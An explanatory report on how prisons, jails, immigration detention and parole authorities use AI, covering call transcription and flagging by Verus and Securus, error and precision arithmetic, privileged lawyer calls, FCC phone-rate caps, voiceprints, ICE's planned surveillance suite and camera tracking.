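# AI agents in prisons, immigration detention and parole: uses, failures and oversight

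## Prisons, immigration detention and parole, and the software used in them

Prisons, jails, immigration detention centres and parole authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to search phone calls, watch cells, estimate who will reoffend, track people after release, answer detainees' questions and draft official records. Most of the software now in use does one narrow job and gives the result to staff. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over several steps and can use tools, for example to send a message or change a record. Agents are still mostly proposals in this field, but the narrower systems already inform decisions about discipline, security level and release.

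Custody means confinement in a prison, a jail or an immigration detention centre. Supervision means the conditions and checks that an authority imposes on a person living outside custody, such as someone on parole. The legal basis and the person who can end the custody or supervision differ for each kind.

### Custody and supervision

A prison holds people whom a court has convicted and sentenced, mostly for serious offences. US state and federal prisons held 1,254,200 people at the end of 2023, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2023* (2025). The sentence largely determines when someone is released, either at the end of the term or after a part of it set by statute. In many states a parole board can also release someone early at its discretion. England and Wales have a similar arrangement for life sentences, in which the court sets a minimum term and the prisoner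 can apply to the Parole Board after serving it.

Jails are a mainly American institution. Cities and counties run them, and most of the people inside are waiting for a court to deal with their case. In mid-2024, 69% had not been convicted (Zeng, 2025, *2024 Preliminary Data Release*). A judge decides whether they may leave and on what terms, and many stay because they cannot afford bail (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026, *Mass Incarceration*). *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) reports 7.9 million admissions a year and an average daily population of 667,700. This implies an average stay of about a month, so software that sorts people in a jail mostly sorts recent arrivals.

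England and Wales keep sentenced and unsentenced people in one prison system. It held 87,712 people on 30 September 2026 (Ministry of Justice, *Offender management*, 2026). Three months earlier, 82% of prisoners were serving a sentence and 18% were on remand, awaiting trial or sentence (Ministry of Justice, *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales*, 2026).

Immigration detention is civil, although it can look just like prison and sometimes occupies the same building. Its official purpose is to make sure that people attend their hearings and leave the country if they lose, whereas criminal custody is meant to punish, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste*. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs the American system. TRAC's *Immigration Detention Quick Facts* (2026)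 reports that ICE was detaining 65,765 people on 11 July 2026, 70.6% of whom had no criminal conviction.

The power to release people from ICE detention is in dispute. ICE can release people itself, and immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department rather than the courts, have traditionally been able to set a bond. Since July 2025, ICE has maintained that a 1996 law makes detention mandatory for people it arrests inside the country who had entered illegally, which generally rules out bond. Several federal courts have rejected that reading, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it.

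The United Kingdom detains far fewer people under immigration powers. It held 2,152 at the end of June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people are detained under immigration powers in the UK?* (2026). The Home Office may detain someone to remove them from the country, to establish who they are, or because they might abscond. Of the people who left detention in the preceding year, just over half left on bail and 64% had been held for less than a month.

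Parole is the part of a sentence that a person serves outside prison under supervision. At the end of 2024, 663,800 adults were on parole in the United States and another 3,030,500 were on probation, which a court usually imposes instead of a prison term (Kaeble, 2026, *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024*). Kaeble also reports that 29% of people who left parole that year, and whose type of exit was known, returned to incarceration. Sawyer and colleagues count at least 125,000 people incarcerated for "technical" violations of supervision rules, such as breaking a curfew or failing to pay a supervision fee, rather than for new crimes. In England and Wales, the authorities recalled people to prison 13,193 times in the first quarter of 2026.

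ICE runs its own supervision program, Alternatives to Detention, which was monitoring 183,181 people in July 2026, nearly three times as many as ICE held in detention. For people under this kind of supervision, an alert from a tracking device can be the first step towards being locked up.

### Agencies, operators and vendors

A public agency has the legal power to detain people. An operator runs the facility or supervision programme, and may be the same agency, another public body or a contractor. A vendor, usually a company but occasionally a nonprofit, supplies the software.

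The agency responsible for most American prisoners also runs their prisons, since private prisons hold under 9% of all incarcerated people by Sawyer and colleagues' count. In contrast, contractors hold most people in ICE custody, though estimates of the share vary. The same count puts about 61% of ICE detainees in sites under contract with private prison companies in January 2026, while the Migration Policy Institute put the share in privately run facilities at about 86% a year earlier. The figures may differ partly because the two counts classify publicly owned, company-run sites differently.

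Another 22% or so were in local jails. A federal agency decides whether detainees there stay, sheriff's deputies keep them locked up, and a phone company carries and records their calls home. The vendor's contract is with the agency or the operator, so the vendor has every reason to build what staff ask for. Detainees chose none of these organizations, and they cannot compare products or cancel.

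Detained people and their families often pay for phone calls. Sawyer and colleagues describe such phone contracts as a way for prisons and jails to shift their costs to families. By about 2020, several of the largest prison phone companies were also developing tools to analyse calls, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Corrections*, a brief from CJTEC, a consortium that assesses technology for American justice agencies. A mother who pays for a call may therefore be paying a company that sells the jail a tool for searching what she says, but she has none of a customer's leverage over it. If the tool misreads her words, neither she nor the vendor will probably ever find out. The vendor is much more likely to get complaints from officers about features that waste their time.

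### Why agencies buy

The first reason agencies give for using this software is usually a shortage of staff. John Shaffer, who co-wrote a 2019 report on prison security for the research organisation RAND, said in CJTEC's brief that automated call monitoring appeals to facilities because they record calls but lack the staff to listen to them all, and most calls are innocuous. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Following the Money of Mass Incarceration 2026* (2026) notes that the number of correctional staff in the United States has fallen since 2017. Incarceration rates fell over the same period, so each officer does not necessarily have more people to watch. Still, Sawyer and colleagues blame constant staff shortages for leaving people with mental illness unmonitored in jails, where suicide is the leading cause of death.

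Violence and self-harm are also part of the British case. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 31,555 assaults in 2025, 6% more than the year before, and 394 deaths, 79 of them self-inflicted, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *Prison Deaths Up 15% in England and Wales Throughout 2025*. Contraband is another constant concern. CJTEC argues in its brief that image analysis can pick out the scans and video clips worth an officer's time. It also expects savings on routine work such as taking notes, filling in forms and reminding people of appointments. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal body that advises prisons and jails, hopes more broadly that AI will improve decisions about risk and rehabilitation.

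These problems, some of which kill people, show why an agency wants help, but they don't show that a product provides it. CJTEC warned that including an application in its brief did not mean that the application would succeed or that anyone had introduced it ethically or cheaply. The success stories it mentioned for call analysis came from the phone companies.

### Classifiers, scores, language models and agents

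"AI" covers very different kinds of software. One kind, the classifier, sorts inputs into categories. For example, a classifier for body-scanner images labels each image as showing a hidden object or not. A positive label produces a flag, a signal to staff that a call, image, message or person deserves attention.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, be violent or abscond. A parole board might read one before a hearing. The score describes a probability across people with similar recorded characteristics, and the board has to decide how to apply it to the individual. An override is a decision by staff to depart from a system's recommendation.

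Language models learn patterns from very large collections of writing and produce new text in response to a request. A probation officer can use one to turn an interview transcript into a draft case note. The draft may read well and still contain something that nobody said in the interview.

An AI agent usually consists of a language model with access to tools. If a man on parole misses a check-in, an agent could look up his schedule, text him to ask why, interpret his reply, book a new appointment and record the episode in his file. A chatbot running on the same model could only exchange messages with him. The difference is permission to change things, and an operator can grant or withdraw that permission without altering the model.

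### How far a system goes

Systems can be sorted into four levels of action. Software that informs gives staff a transcript, an alert or a flag without proposing a decision. Software that recommends also proposes the decision, such as a security level. Software that communicates deals directly with the detained or supervised person. Software that acts takes a step without a member of staff approving it first.

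CJTEC's brief used a different scale, from no AI to full automation, which measures how much of the human's work the machine takes over. It doesn't measure whether the person in custody receives the output directly. This matters because if a chatbot gives a detainee the wrong deadline for an appeal, the harm may be done before any officer could step in.

Call monitoring and risk scores are the established uses. Cristina Pullen, a law student who surveyed the field in December 2025, reports that Alabama, Georgia, New York and other states commonly use speech recognition to transcribe and scan calls. She also reports that judges in Virginia have used reoffending scores in more than 50,000 convictions. A short-staffed county jail in Georgia was testing six-foot robots for night patrols. Pullen treats therapy chatbots for prisoners as promising but not yet established.

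| Use | Level of action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and searching phone calls | Informs | In use |
| Checking scans and video for contraband or unusual activity | Informs | In use |
| Robot patrols | Informs | On trial |
| Location tracking after release | Informs | In use |
| Drafting case notes and reports | Informs | In use |
| Risk scores for sentencing, parole and supervision | Recommends | In use |
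| Automated reminders and questionnaires for people under supervision | Communicates | In use |
| Therapy chatbots in custody | Communicates | Proposed |
| Agents that carry a case task through several steps | Acts | Proposed |

Drafting fits the scheme badly. A draft only informs the officer who reads it, but it becomes the record once the officer signs it, and the next official to open the file may not know that software wrote it. The level of action describes what the software does, so it gives little indication of how much thought the human puts in afterwards.

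### Errors, and who bears them

A false positive is a flag or high score for a person or event that did not warrant it. Precision is the share of flags or high scores that prove correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the predicted event is in the group being examined. If the event is rare, a system can classify the great majority of phone calls correctly and still produce flags that are mostly wrong, because harmless calls so outnumber the others. Shaffer's remark that most calls are innocuous is a good argument for not making officers listen to them all, but it is also a reason to expect low precision from a tool that screens them instead.

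When a system is meant to prevent suicide, a missed emergency can be worse than a false alarm. Tuning it to miss fewer emergencies normally produces more false alarms, and someone has to answer them.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Short staffing probably makes it worse, since an agency that bought software because it had too few people to listen to calls may also have too few to check the calls the software flags. A low rate of overrides could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody is reading them closely.

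A detained person depends on one operator for food, medical care, safety and contact with family, whereas someone wrongly turned down by a bank's software can often try another bank. An error can lead the operator to take an adverse action, meaning any step that worsens the person's position, such as discipline, isolation, a higher security level or refusal of release. This dependence is dangerous even without software. *This Week by the {Immigration} Numbers (November 9, 2026)* (Kocher, 2026) reports, from records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained, that ICE's own investigators found deficient medical care in 23 of 29 reviews of deaths in detention. A person placed in isolation over a misheard phone call cannot easily obtain the recording or find a witness. Outside help is also scarce. Bail for Immigration Detainees' *Access to legal advice in immigration detention falls to record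 low* (2026) reports that only 27% of respondents to a spring 2026 survey across five British removal centres had a lawyer. A detained person can file a formal complaint, called a grievance, but it goes to the same operator that acted on the error.

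## Listening to calls and reading messages

Prisons and jails recorded phone calls long before they had software to search them. In Riverside County, California, people in jail made more than 2.8 million calls lasting 25.5 million minutes in fiscal year 2022–23, according to the county's request to buy a search tool. Listening to all of them would take 425,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 200 people. Staff could play recordings through the county's phone provider, Securus, but could search only by phone number or by the personal identification number that each caller enters. The recordings were therefore of little use to an investigator who didn't already know whose calls to play.

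The county wanted to add Verus, a product sold since 2017 by the Texas company LEO Technologies, often called LeoTech. Florida signed a deal with the company in 2023, and Ohio's 2025 budget included $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every prison call, The Marshall Project reported in *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025). The federal prison system has since awarded LEO Technologies a five-year contract worth more than $106 million for transcription and translation, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*. The sheriff's office in New Orleans also plans to monitor jail calls with AI, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). Many of the big prison phone companies now include AI monitoring in their standard service, so a jail may get it without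 seeking it out.

### From a recording to a consequence

Take an invented call. A man in jail tells his sister that he is going to kill their brother for selling his car.

The phone system plays a notice that it is recording and then stores the audio, which speech-recognition software turns into text. LEO Technologies' *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract* offers transcription for all "authorized" communications from a facility, which presumably means those the authorities may lawfully monitor. Messages typed on a tablet are already text, so they don't need to be transcribed.

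The software then searches the text. A keyword search would find the word "kill". A language model would classify the whole passage as a likely threat or as something else. Either could produce a flag for a person to review, and that person may not work for the jail. LEO Technologies places its own investigators inside the agencies that hire it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*.

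A reviewer who reads only the transcript will miss the sister's laugh, which may be audible on the recording. If the reviewer takes the remark seriously, staff might warn the brother, open a criminal investigation, cut off the man's phone access or put him in isolation. The software only provides information, but the excerpt it selects shapes what staff know about the conversation.

LEO Technologies now markets its products as "agentic". *The Verus Platform* (Coulter, 2026), an article the company sponsored, uses the word for software that continuously links records, ranks possible risks and passes the results to staff. An AI agent in the fuller sense would also act on the risk, for example by blocking a phone number, but the article describes no such action. The platform can combine calls with health records, financial transactions and investigative files, so a flagged remark about pills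 could reach an investigator together with the caller's medical history.

### Keyword lists and language models

The early version of Verus was fairly simple. LEO Technologies described it in a fact sheet from about 2020 as an add-on that gave a jail's existing phone system near-real-time transcripts, keyword searches and alerts. Amazon's cloud services transcribed the calls. The company's investigators gave the system keywords, phrases and regional prison slang, and LEO Technologies advertised that each site could have its own vocabulary.

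An auditor can read a keyword list. If a word on it causes a flag, someone can find out which word and remove it if it keeps flagging innocent conversations. But words have several meanings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a patent from Global Tel*Link, a large phone company now called ViaPath, for software that would match slang to topics. "Blow" would count as a reference to drugs and, more narrowly, to drug dealing. EFF notes that a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product. A simple search for "blow" would also flag a father telling his daughter to blow out her candles, and miss two people who had agreed to say "flour" instead.

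Keyword searches are also easy to repurpose. A sheriff who bought Verus to catch drug smugglers could begin monitoring illness by adding a few words to a list. The Marshall Project notes that at least three states used Verus during the pandemic to look for mentions of coronavirus. LEO Technologies promoted this as a way to identify sick prisoners, and in the same document offered intelligence from calls to support police patrols and to help short-handed jails decide where to put staff.

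Securus president Kevin Elder told MIT Technology Review in late 2025 that the company had begun in 2023 to build AI tools from its archive of recorded calls. It trained one language model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was working on others for particular states and counties. By the time of the interview, it had been piloting the tools on live communications for about a year, at places it declined to name. The models scan phone and video calls, texts and emails and mark passages for people to review. Investigators can use them on randomly selected conversations or on people they already suspect.

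A language model can detect a plan that contains no suspicious words, and it can use the rest of a conversation to recognize a joke, so it may make fewer obvious mistakes than a keyword list. Its remaining mistakes are harder to trace because there is no list of words to check. The model can be asked why it flagged a call, but its explanation may not match what triggered the flag. An update to the model can also change which conversations it flags, even if nobody at the jail decided to change the policy.

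The training data also matter, and Securus has disclosed little about how it used them. Past calls have to be labeled according to whether they involved crime. If the company relied on calls that investigators had pursued, the model would learn what investigators tend to pursue. Plots that nobody noticed would be labeled as innocent conversation, and any group that officers watched more closely would supply more of the calls labeled as criminal.

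The two approaches are also converging. LEO Technologies' Texas contract includes "model driven" notifications about possible crimes, mental health crises and sexual abuse, as well as searches. Buyers of either product would benefit from knowing how often its flags are right.

### Errors in the transcript

Researchers usually measure transcription with the word error rate. They count the words that the software replaced (S), left out (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

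WER = (S + D + I) / N

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Verus used Amazon's transcription, and LEO Technologies has said that Amazon's language processing supports "non-biased" analysis of phone calls. Buyers have good reason to ask for proof of that claim, given the Stanford results. Current systems are much better, though, so the 2020 error rates may not apply to calls made today.

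Newer systems can also invent speech. Koenecke and other colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. Of these inventions, 38% contained harmful material, including violence that nobody had mentioned. Verus was built on a different system, from Amazon, and the researchers tested 2023 versions of Whisper. But invented sentences are especially dangerous in a jail because they are harder to notice than garbled ones. Someone who reads an invented threat would have to play the audio to discover that the caller never made it.

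Calls from custody are also hard to transcribe. Phone lines carry a narrow range of sound, cell blocks are noisy and callers use slang. Verus turns Spanish speech into a Spanish transcript and then into English, and either step can lose the meaning. In the final transcript, a threat can look the same as a film quotation or a figure of speech.

Neither LEO Technologies nor Securus has published the precision of its flags or a word error rate for calls from custody in any dialect or language. Measuring the word error rate would cost very little compared with a $106 million contract. At Riverside's average of about nine minutes per call, a random sample of 500 calls would contain about 75 hours of audio, which people could transcribe by hand to compare error rates by language and dialect.

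### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with perfect transcripts, rare events are hard to flag accurately. In a hypothetical facility that scans 100,000 calls, 100 concern a planned crime. The system catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, which would be respectable figures for a difficult task.

Of the system's 2,088 flags, 90 are correct and 1,998 are false. Its precision is therefore about 4%, meaning that about 1 in 23 flags identifies a planned crime.

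A second review by staff helps. Suppose they listen to every flagged call, recognise 90% of the real plans and uphold 5% of the false flags. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones. If the reviewers are rushed and uphold half of the false flags, most of the benefit disappears.

| Hypothetical stage | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 1,998 | about 4% |
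| After careful review | 81 | about 100 | about 45% |
| After rushed review | 81 | 999 | about 8% |

At nine minutes per call, carefully reviewing 2,088 calls takes about 313 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also discard nine real plans, in addition to the ten that the software missed. More than half of the flags that remain after review are still wrong, so they can justify an investigation but are a poor basis for punishment.

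The same arithmetic is also a good argument for the software. Listening to all 100,000 calls would take 15,000 hours, and the system cuts that by about 98% while still flagging most of the real plans. If an agency uses flags to choose which calls to review, 4% might be quite acceptable, but it becomes dangerous when staff treat a flag as proof of a plan.

The reviewer also needs better information than the software had. Someone who reads the same faulty transcript is likely to repeat the software's mistake. Listening to the audio takes longer, but it lets the reviewer catch misheard words. For a call in Spanish or Vietnamese, the reviewer needs to speak the language.

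Narrowing the search improves precision even more. Suppose investigators have separate grounds to suspect a small group of people, and 50 of the group's 1,000 calls concern a planned crime. The same software would produce 45 correct flags and 19 false ones, a precision of about 70%. Scanning everyone lowers precision. At the same 2% rate of wrong flags, Riverside's 2.8 million calls a year would produce about 56,000 false flags, or about 150 a day.

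### Crimes and suicides said to be prevented

The case for monitoring starts with the fact that people organise violence, drug smuggling and witness intimidation from inside, and the victims may be other prisoners. In a sponsored article, *The Unexpected Frontier for AI*, Securus executives Elder and Matthew (2025) argue that analysing digital communication can give officers time to calm a conflict before it turns violent, but they give no figures to support this.

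The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a news report credits these systems with helping to solve crimes and stop violence, smuggling and suicide attempts. LEO Technologies supplied a partial transcript of one call in which a prisoner allegedly threatened to kill the judge and the prosecutor in his case. The company's pandemic document describes incidents in which keyword alerts led staff to calls with urgent information. Elder told MIT Technology Review that Securus's monitoring had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but Securus didn't give the magazine an example of a case that its new language models had uncovered.

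Some of these stories are probably true. Even a much worse system should find some real threats if it scans millions of calls. The stories leave out how many flags led nowhere, and don't show whether an informant or an ordinary investigation would have found the same plot. No one has published an independent evaluation of Verus or Securus's models that compares violence, contraband or suicides in places with and without them.

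Missed crimes are even harder to count. Staff rarely listen to calls that the software didn't flag, so they usually can't tell a missed plot from an innocent conversation. An agency could estimate the miss rate by having people listen to a random sample of unflagged calls. But if one call in a thousand concerns a crime and the software flags most of those, the sample would have to be very large to include even a handful of misses. The agency could also take crimes it discovered in other ways and check whether the software had flagged the related calls beforehand.

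In suicide prevention, an agency could reasonably tolerate many false alarms if a flag only brings a nurse to the cell for a conversation. But prisoners will learn not to tell their families how bad they feel if a flag leads to isolation under constant watch. Coulter reports that Verus supports suicide prevention by flagging worrying language in real time, but does not report what staff do next or how many people it has helped.

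Monitoring may also weaken prisoners' contact with their families, which helps keep prisons safer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone rates, says this contact reduces reoffending and helps people return to society. People are already guarded on recorded calls, and they will presumably be more so if they know software examines every sentence. Defenders of monitoring can answer that prisoners have long known their calls are recorded and call home anyway. Nobody has measured the effect of adding AI.

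### Consent and the person on the other end

Both people hear a recorded notice that the call isn't private, and staying on the line is supposed to count as consent. Bianca Tylek, who directs Worth Rises, which campaigns against the prison industry, told MIT Technology Review that this consent is coerced because prisoners have no other way to speak to their families. That is slightly too strong, since prisoners can also write letters or wait for a visit. But a visit may require a day's travel, and a letter is too slow for urgent arrangements, such as who will collect the children.

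Consent to recording also isn't obviously consent to training. Someone who hears the notice can expect that a guard might listen, but has little reason to expect a company to build a product from seven years of these conversations. Securus told the magazine that the training is meant to find broader patterns, not to target individuals, and that facilities set their own recording policies. It didn't directly say whether prisoners could opt out. Opting out later might achieve little, because deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

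The sister in the invented call has committed no crime and is not in custody, but her words still enter the system. EFF found that Global Tel*Link had marketed features to detect words spoken by either party and to measure emotion during a call. It also found that Florida's prison system had signed a contract in 2020 for access to the company's call-analysis product. EFF also describes a Securus patent for linking phone numbers, names and voice data to map networks of associates. Such a map could include a grandmother or a pastor simply because they answer the phone often.

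Call monitoring also extends to identifying speakers by voice. LEO Technologies began selling a tool for this in July 2026, as Stan reported in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (2026). ICE is consulting vendors about building voice profiles from archived calls, including profiles of people outside detention, according to Manríquez (2026) in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*. Beryl Lipton, who studies prison surveillance at EFF, told The Marshall Project that her main concern was how agencies store such data and later feed it into other systems. Someone could read a flag in a file years later without knowing that staff had dismissed it.

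### Recorded calls with lawyers

A privileged communication is a confidential exchange, especially one with a lawyer, that the authorities may not monitor. Phone systems generally protect such calls with a list of numbers not to record. Because the systems record by default, they will record a lawyer's call if the number was never added to the list, if a clerk mistyped it or if the lawyer is using a new phone.

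In 2015, The Intercept found at least 14,000 recorded conversations between prisoners and lawyers in a leaked set of more than 70 million Securus call records. The Marshall Project reports that people in several states have since sued Securus over recordings of privileged calls. The company has settled some of the cases and denies recording protected calls on purpose. Even an unintentional recording can expose a defendant's legal strategy to investigators with access to the archive.

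Automatic transcription makes it more harmful to record a defendant's call with his lawyer by mistake. Such a recording used to remain unheard unless someone chose to play it. Now software may transcribe it within minutes, and the conversation will naturally contain many of the words investigators search for, since the lawyer may ask about the gun, the money and the witness. A flag could then send investigators the passages that the law most protects from them. If the company also uses its call archive to train models, it may train them on privileged conversations.

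Vendors could reduce this risk by checking numbers against public registers of lawyers before transcribing a call, and by stopping as soon as either speaker identifies the call as a legal one. The second safeguard still requires the software to process the start of a privileged call. Keeping lawyers' numbers off the recording system is better.

### Who pays for monitoring

Taxpayers pay for some of this surveillance, as in Ohio's budget, and callers pay for some through the price of phone calls. LEO Technologies said in its early fact sheet that it had never raised phone rates for its clients' prisoners, and that some agencies had taken a lower commission, the share of call revenue that a phone company gives a jail. In those cases, families' spending on calls arguably paid for the monitoring even though the price stayed the same.

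The FCC caps what phone companies may charge for calls from prison. The Martha Wright-Reed Act, which Congress passed in the winter of 2022–23, requires rates that are fair to both callers and companies. The FCC must also consider the cost of security measures "necessary" to provide the service, and much of the dispute is about what counts as necessary. Blocking calls to a victim's number is plausibly part of running a prison phone service, while searching a mother's conversation for evidence looks more like police work.

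In 2024, the FCC tried to make this distinction. It sorted security costs into seven categories and set each cap between a low and a high estimate of the industry's costs. The low estimate included only two of the categories and left out recording, call monitoring and voice biometrics. In October 2025, the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) reversed this by including all seven categories in both estimates, so companies can now recover monitoring costs from callers within the caps. Companies had to comply by 6 April 2026.

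The first of the FCC's two main reasons was poor data. Companies had reported $569.9 million in security costs but categorised them inconsistently, with some putting number-blocking and help with investigations in the same category. The two largest providers had also assigned a very different share of their expenses to security than the rest of the industry, which together reported only about 3.3%. The agency decided to count all the reported security costs until it had better figures. This favours the companies, because callers cover the doubtful costs in the meantime.

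The FCC's second reason was that the lower caps had led some jails to give up security tools and others to stop offering calls. Prison Policy Initiative objects in *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* that neither the companies nor the FCC has published data to support these claims. Prison Legal News found evidence of only one jail, in Baxter County, Arkansas, that had cut off calls in response to the caps.

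Prison Legal News puts the new effective caps at 11 cents a minute in most prisons and between 10 and 19 cents in jails, with the highest rate in the smallest jails. A 15-minute call from a prison can cost $1.65. Worth Rises estimates that families will pay $215 million more each year than under the 2024 caps, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families*. Monitoring accounts for only part of that increase, because the FCC also stopped counting free minutes when it calculated the average cost and let companies add two cents a minute for the facilities' own expenses. States can set lower caps. California's permanent cap for in-state calls is 4.5 cents a minute, according to an Orange County contract amendment.

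The federal caps are interim. In the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau and Office of Economics and Analytics Seek Comment* (2026), staff proposed that each company list every security measure it sells and report the cost of each. Securus wants the agency to drop the seven categories, arguing that they don't match how any provider keeps its books. Worth Rises wants finer categories that would separate surveillance from other security services. Until companies report these costs in more detail, a family can't find out how much of its phone bill pays for software that analyses its conversations.

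The courts may settle part of the question first. In the autumn of 2026, a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 order, according to UCC Media Justice, a church-based advocacy group that took part in the case. The same court is now considering challenges to the 2025 order, including Direct Action for Rights and Equality's *Petition for Review* (2025), and will address the treatment of security costs in that case. UCC Media Justice expects oral argument in 2027, and callers can still be charged for the monitoring in the meantime.

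## Voiceprints, cameras, sensors and robots

Software can also identify who is speaking on a recorded call by their voice. Together with cameras, wristbands and the facility's records, it can reconstruct where someone went, whom they met and whom they phoned. Officials and vendors often promote these tools as a way to prevent deaths in custody, but hardly anyone has published the figures needed to check whether they do.

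### How a voiceprint works

A voiceprint is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents a person's voice. Software creates it from recorded speech in a step called enrolment. Developers train the software on many speakers so that two recordings of the same person produce more similar lists than recordings of different people.

Some prisons enrol people in voiceprint systems openly, by having them repeat set phrases. The Intercept reported in 2019 that American prisons had enrolled hundreds of thousands of people, often as a condition of using the phone. An operator can also use recordings of old calls to enrol people without their knowledge. It then relies on the name attached to each recording, so if one man borrowed another's phone PIN, his voiceprint will be under the wrong name.

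To compare an unknown voice with a stored profile, the software computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, a and b:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The software reports a match if s reaches a threshold the vendor or operator has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the software links a voice to the wrong person, but increases missed matches, in which it fails to recognise the right one.

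The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. Suppose ICE searched for one unknown voice among profiles of the 65,765 people it was holding in July 2026, with these invented error rates:

| Threshold | False matches per comparison | Expected false matches in one search | Chance of missing the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 1,000 | about 66 | 2% |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | about 7 | 5% |
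| Strict | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.7 | 12% |

Even at the strict setting, a search has roughly a 48% chance of producing at least one false match. The loose setting would be reasonable for checking whether a caller is the person whose PIN they entered. That check takes a single comparison, and a missed match is the error that hurts the caller, because a man with a bad cold could be disciplined for lending out his PIN.

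Phone lines and noisy cell blocks probably make both kinds of error more common, but no vendor appears to have published error rates for voice matching on calls from custody.

### ICE's request for information

Manríquez reported in November 2026 that ICE wants to build voice profiles of tens of thousands of detainees from millions of calls in its archives. The agency calls the product the "Integrated SI-Powered Detention Communications and Video Intelligence Suite". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind.

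The suite is not in use, and ICE may never buy it. The agency has issued a request for information, a form of market research in which agencies ask companies what they could supply. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer issued the request for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch that detains and deports people. On 27 October ICE posted 133 answers to questions from possible vendors, and it gave companies until 29 October to respond.

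The suite would combine voice biometrics, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct detainees' activity, according to *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026). After a fight, for example, an officer might receive a timeline showing that a detainee phoned a cousin at 2:10, walked to the yard at 2:30 and changed dormitories that night. Assembling this by hand could take hours. But some entries would depend on voice or video matches, and an officer reading the timeline might not notice that a match was weak.

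The voice profiles would also cover people outside detention who answer detainees' calls. A woman without legal status might fear that answering her husband's call would help ICE find and deport her. Her fear may prove unfounded, but a database of outside voices would be well suited to finding people like her. It would also be harder to label correctly than a database of detainees, because a phone number identifies only the subscriber, and a neighbour may have answered.

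When a would-be contractor asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had "not specified a retention period" at this stage. Agencies normally leave many details open this early, but this one is worth settling before the system is designed, because a company can build in automatic deletion more easily than it can trace copies later. People can't change their voice after a leak the way they can change a password. Without a limit, someone who spent three weeks in detention and then won their case could stay in the database for life.

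### Following people on camera

Software that interprets video usually works in stages. A detection model first draws a box around each person in a frame and gives the box a confidence score. A tracker then uses position and appearance to link the boxes that seem to show the same person from frame to frame. When two people cross paths or stand in a crowd, the tracker can confuse one with the other.

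To follow someone from one camera to the next, the software compares appearances much as it compares voices. Clothing helps a great deal in a shopping centre but far less in a prison where everyone wears the same uniform. The system there has to rely more on faces, body shape or an electronic wristband, but cameras mounted high on a wall often capture faces badly.

Another model estimates from posture and movement whether a few seconds of video show a fight, a fall or nothing unusual. Play-fighting looks a lot like fighting, and a man who has collapsed on his bunk can look asleep. Suicide attempts are probably the hardest events to detect, because the person may barely move or may choose a spot the camera doesn't cover. Developers also have few recordings of real attempts to train on and presumably use staged ones.

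Harris County, Texas, is considering cameras of this kind for its jail, which has had years of deaths and staff shortages. The county has requested information on cameras that could spot threats and medical emergencies and reduce staff workload, according to ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026). In July 2026 officials said they had not decided whether to buy any. Ashesh Jain, the chief executive of the camera company Coram AI, told ABC News that AI cameras, unlike a jail superintendent, can be everywhere at once, and that they can reconstruct an inmate's movements over a whole day. Reconstructing movements has nothing to do with emergencies, and if the tracker mixes up two men during a fight, it could place the wrong one at the scene.

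Tracy Woodson-Smith, whose son Kevin Smith Jr. died in the jail in 2023 after a medical emergency, supports the idea. She said that if he was having an asthma attack, the AI could have zoomed in on him and alerted the guards. Her hope is reasonable, but an asthma attack is hard for a camera to detect because a person who can't breathe may sit upright and fairly still. The county should ask vendors to demonstrate that their product can detect one.

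Hong Kong probably has the best-documented smart-prison programme in East Asia. CNN reported in 2019 that its Correctional Services Department was introducing wristbands that measure location and heart rate, cameras that detect fights and self-harm, and robots that search prisoners' faeces for drugs. In 2021 the department opened what it calls its first smart prison, Tai Tam Gap Correctional Institution. Public accounts come largely from the department and describe the equipment in far more detail than the results. They are good evidence that a prison can install these systems, but they don't establish whether deaths have fallen.

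### Headcounts in Oklahoma

Oklahoma's former corrections director, Steven Harpe, wanted to use body cameras and mounted cameras to count prisoners by identifying their faces. Harpe told Government Technology that the state's 23 prisons each do 11 counts a day, at a total cost of about $64 million a year, according to *Oklahoma prisons use AI to improve security and operations*.

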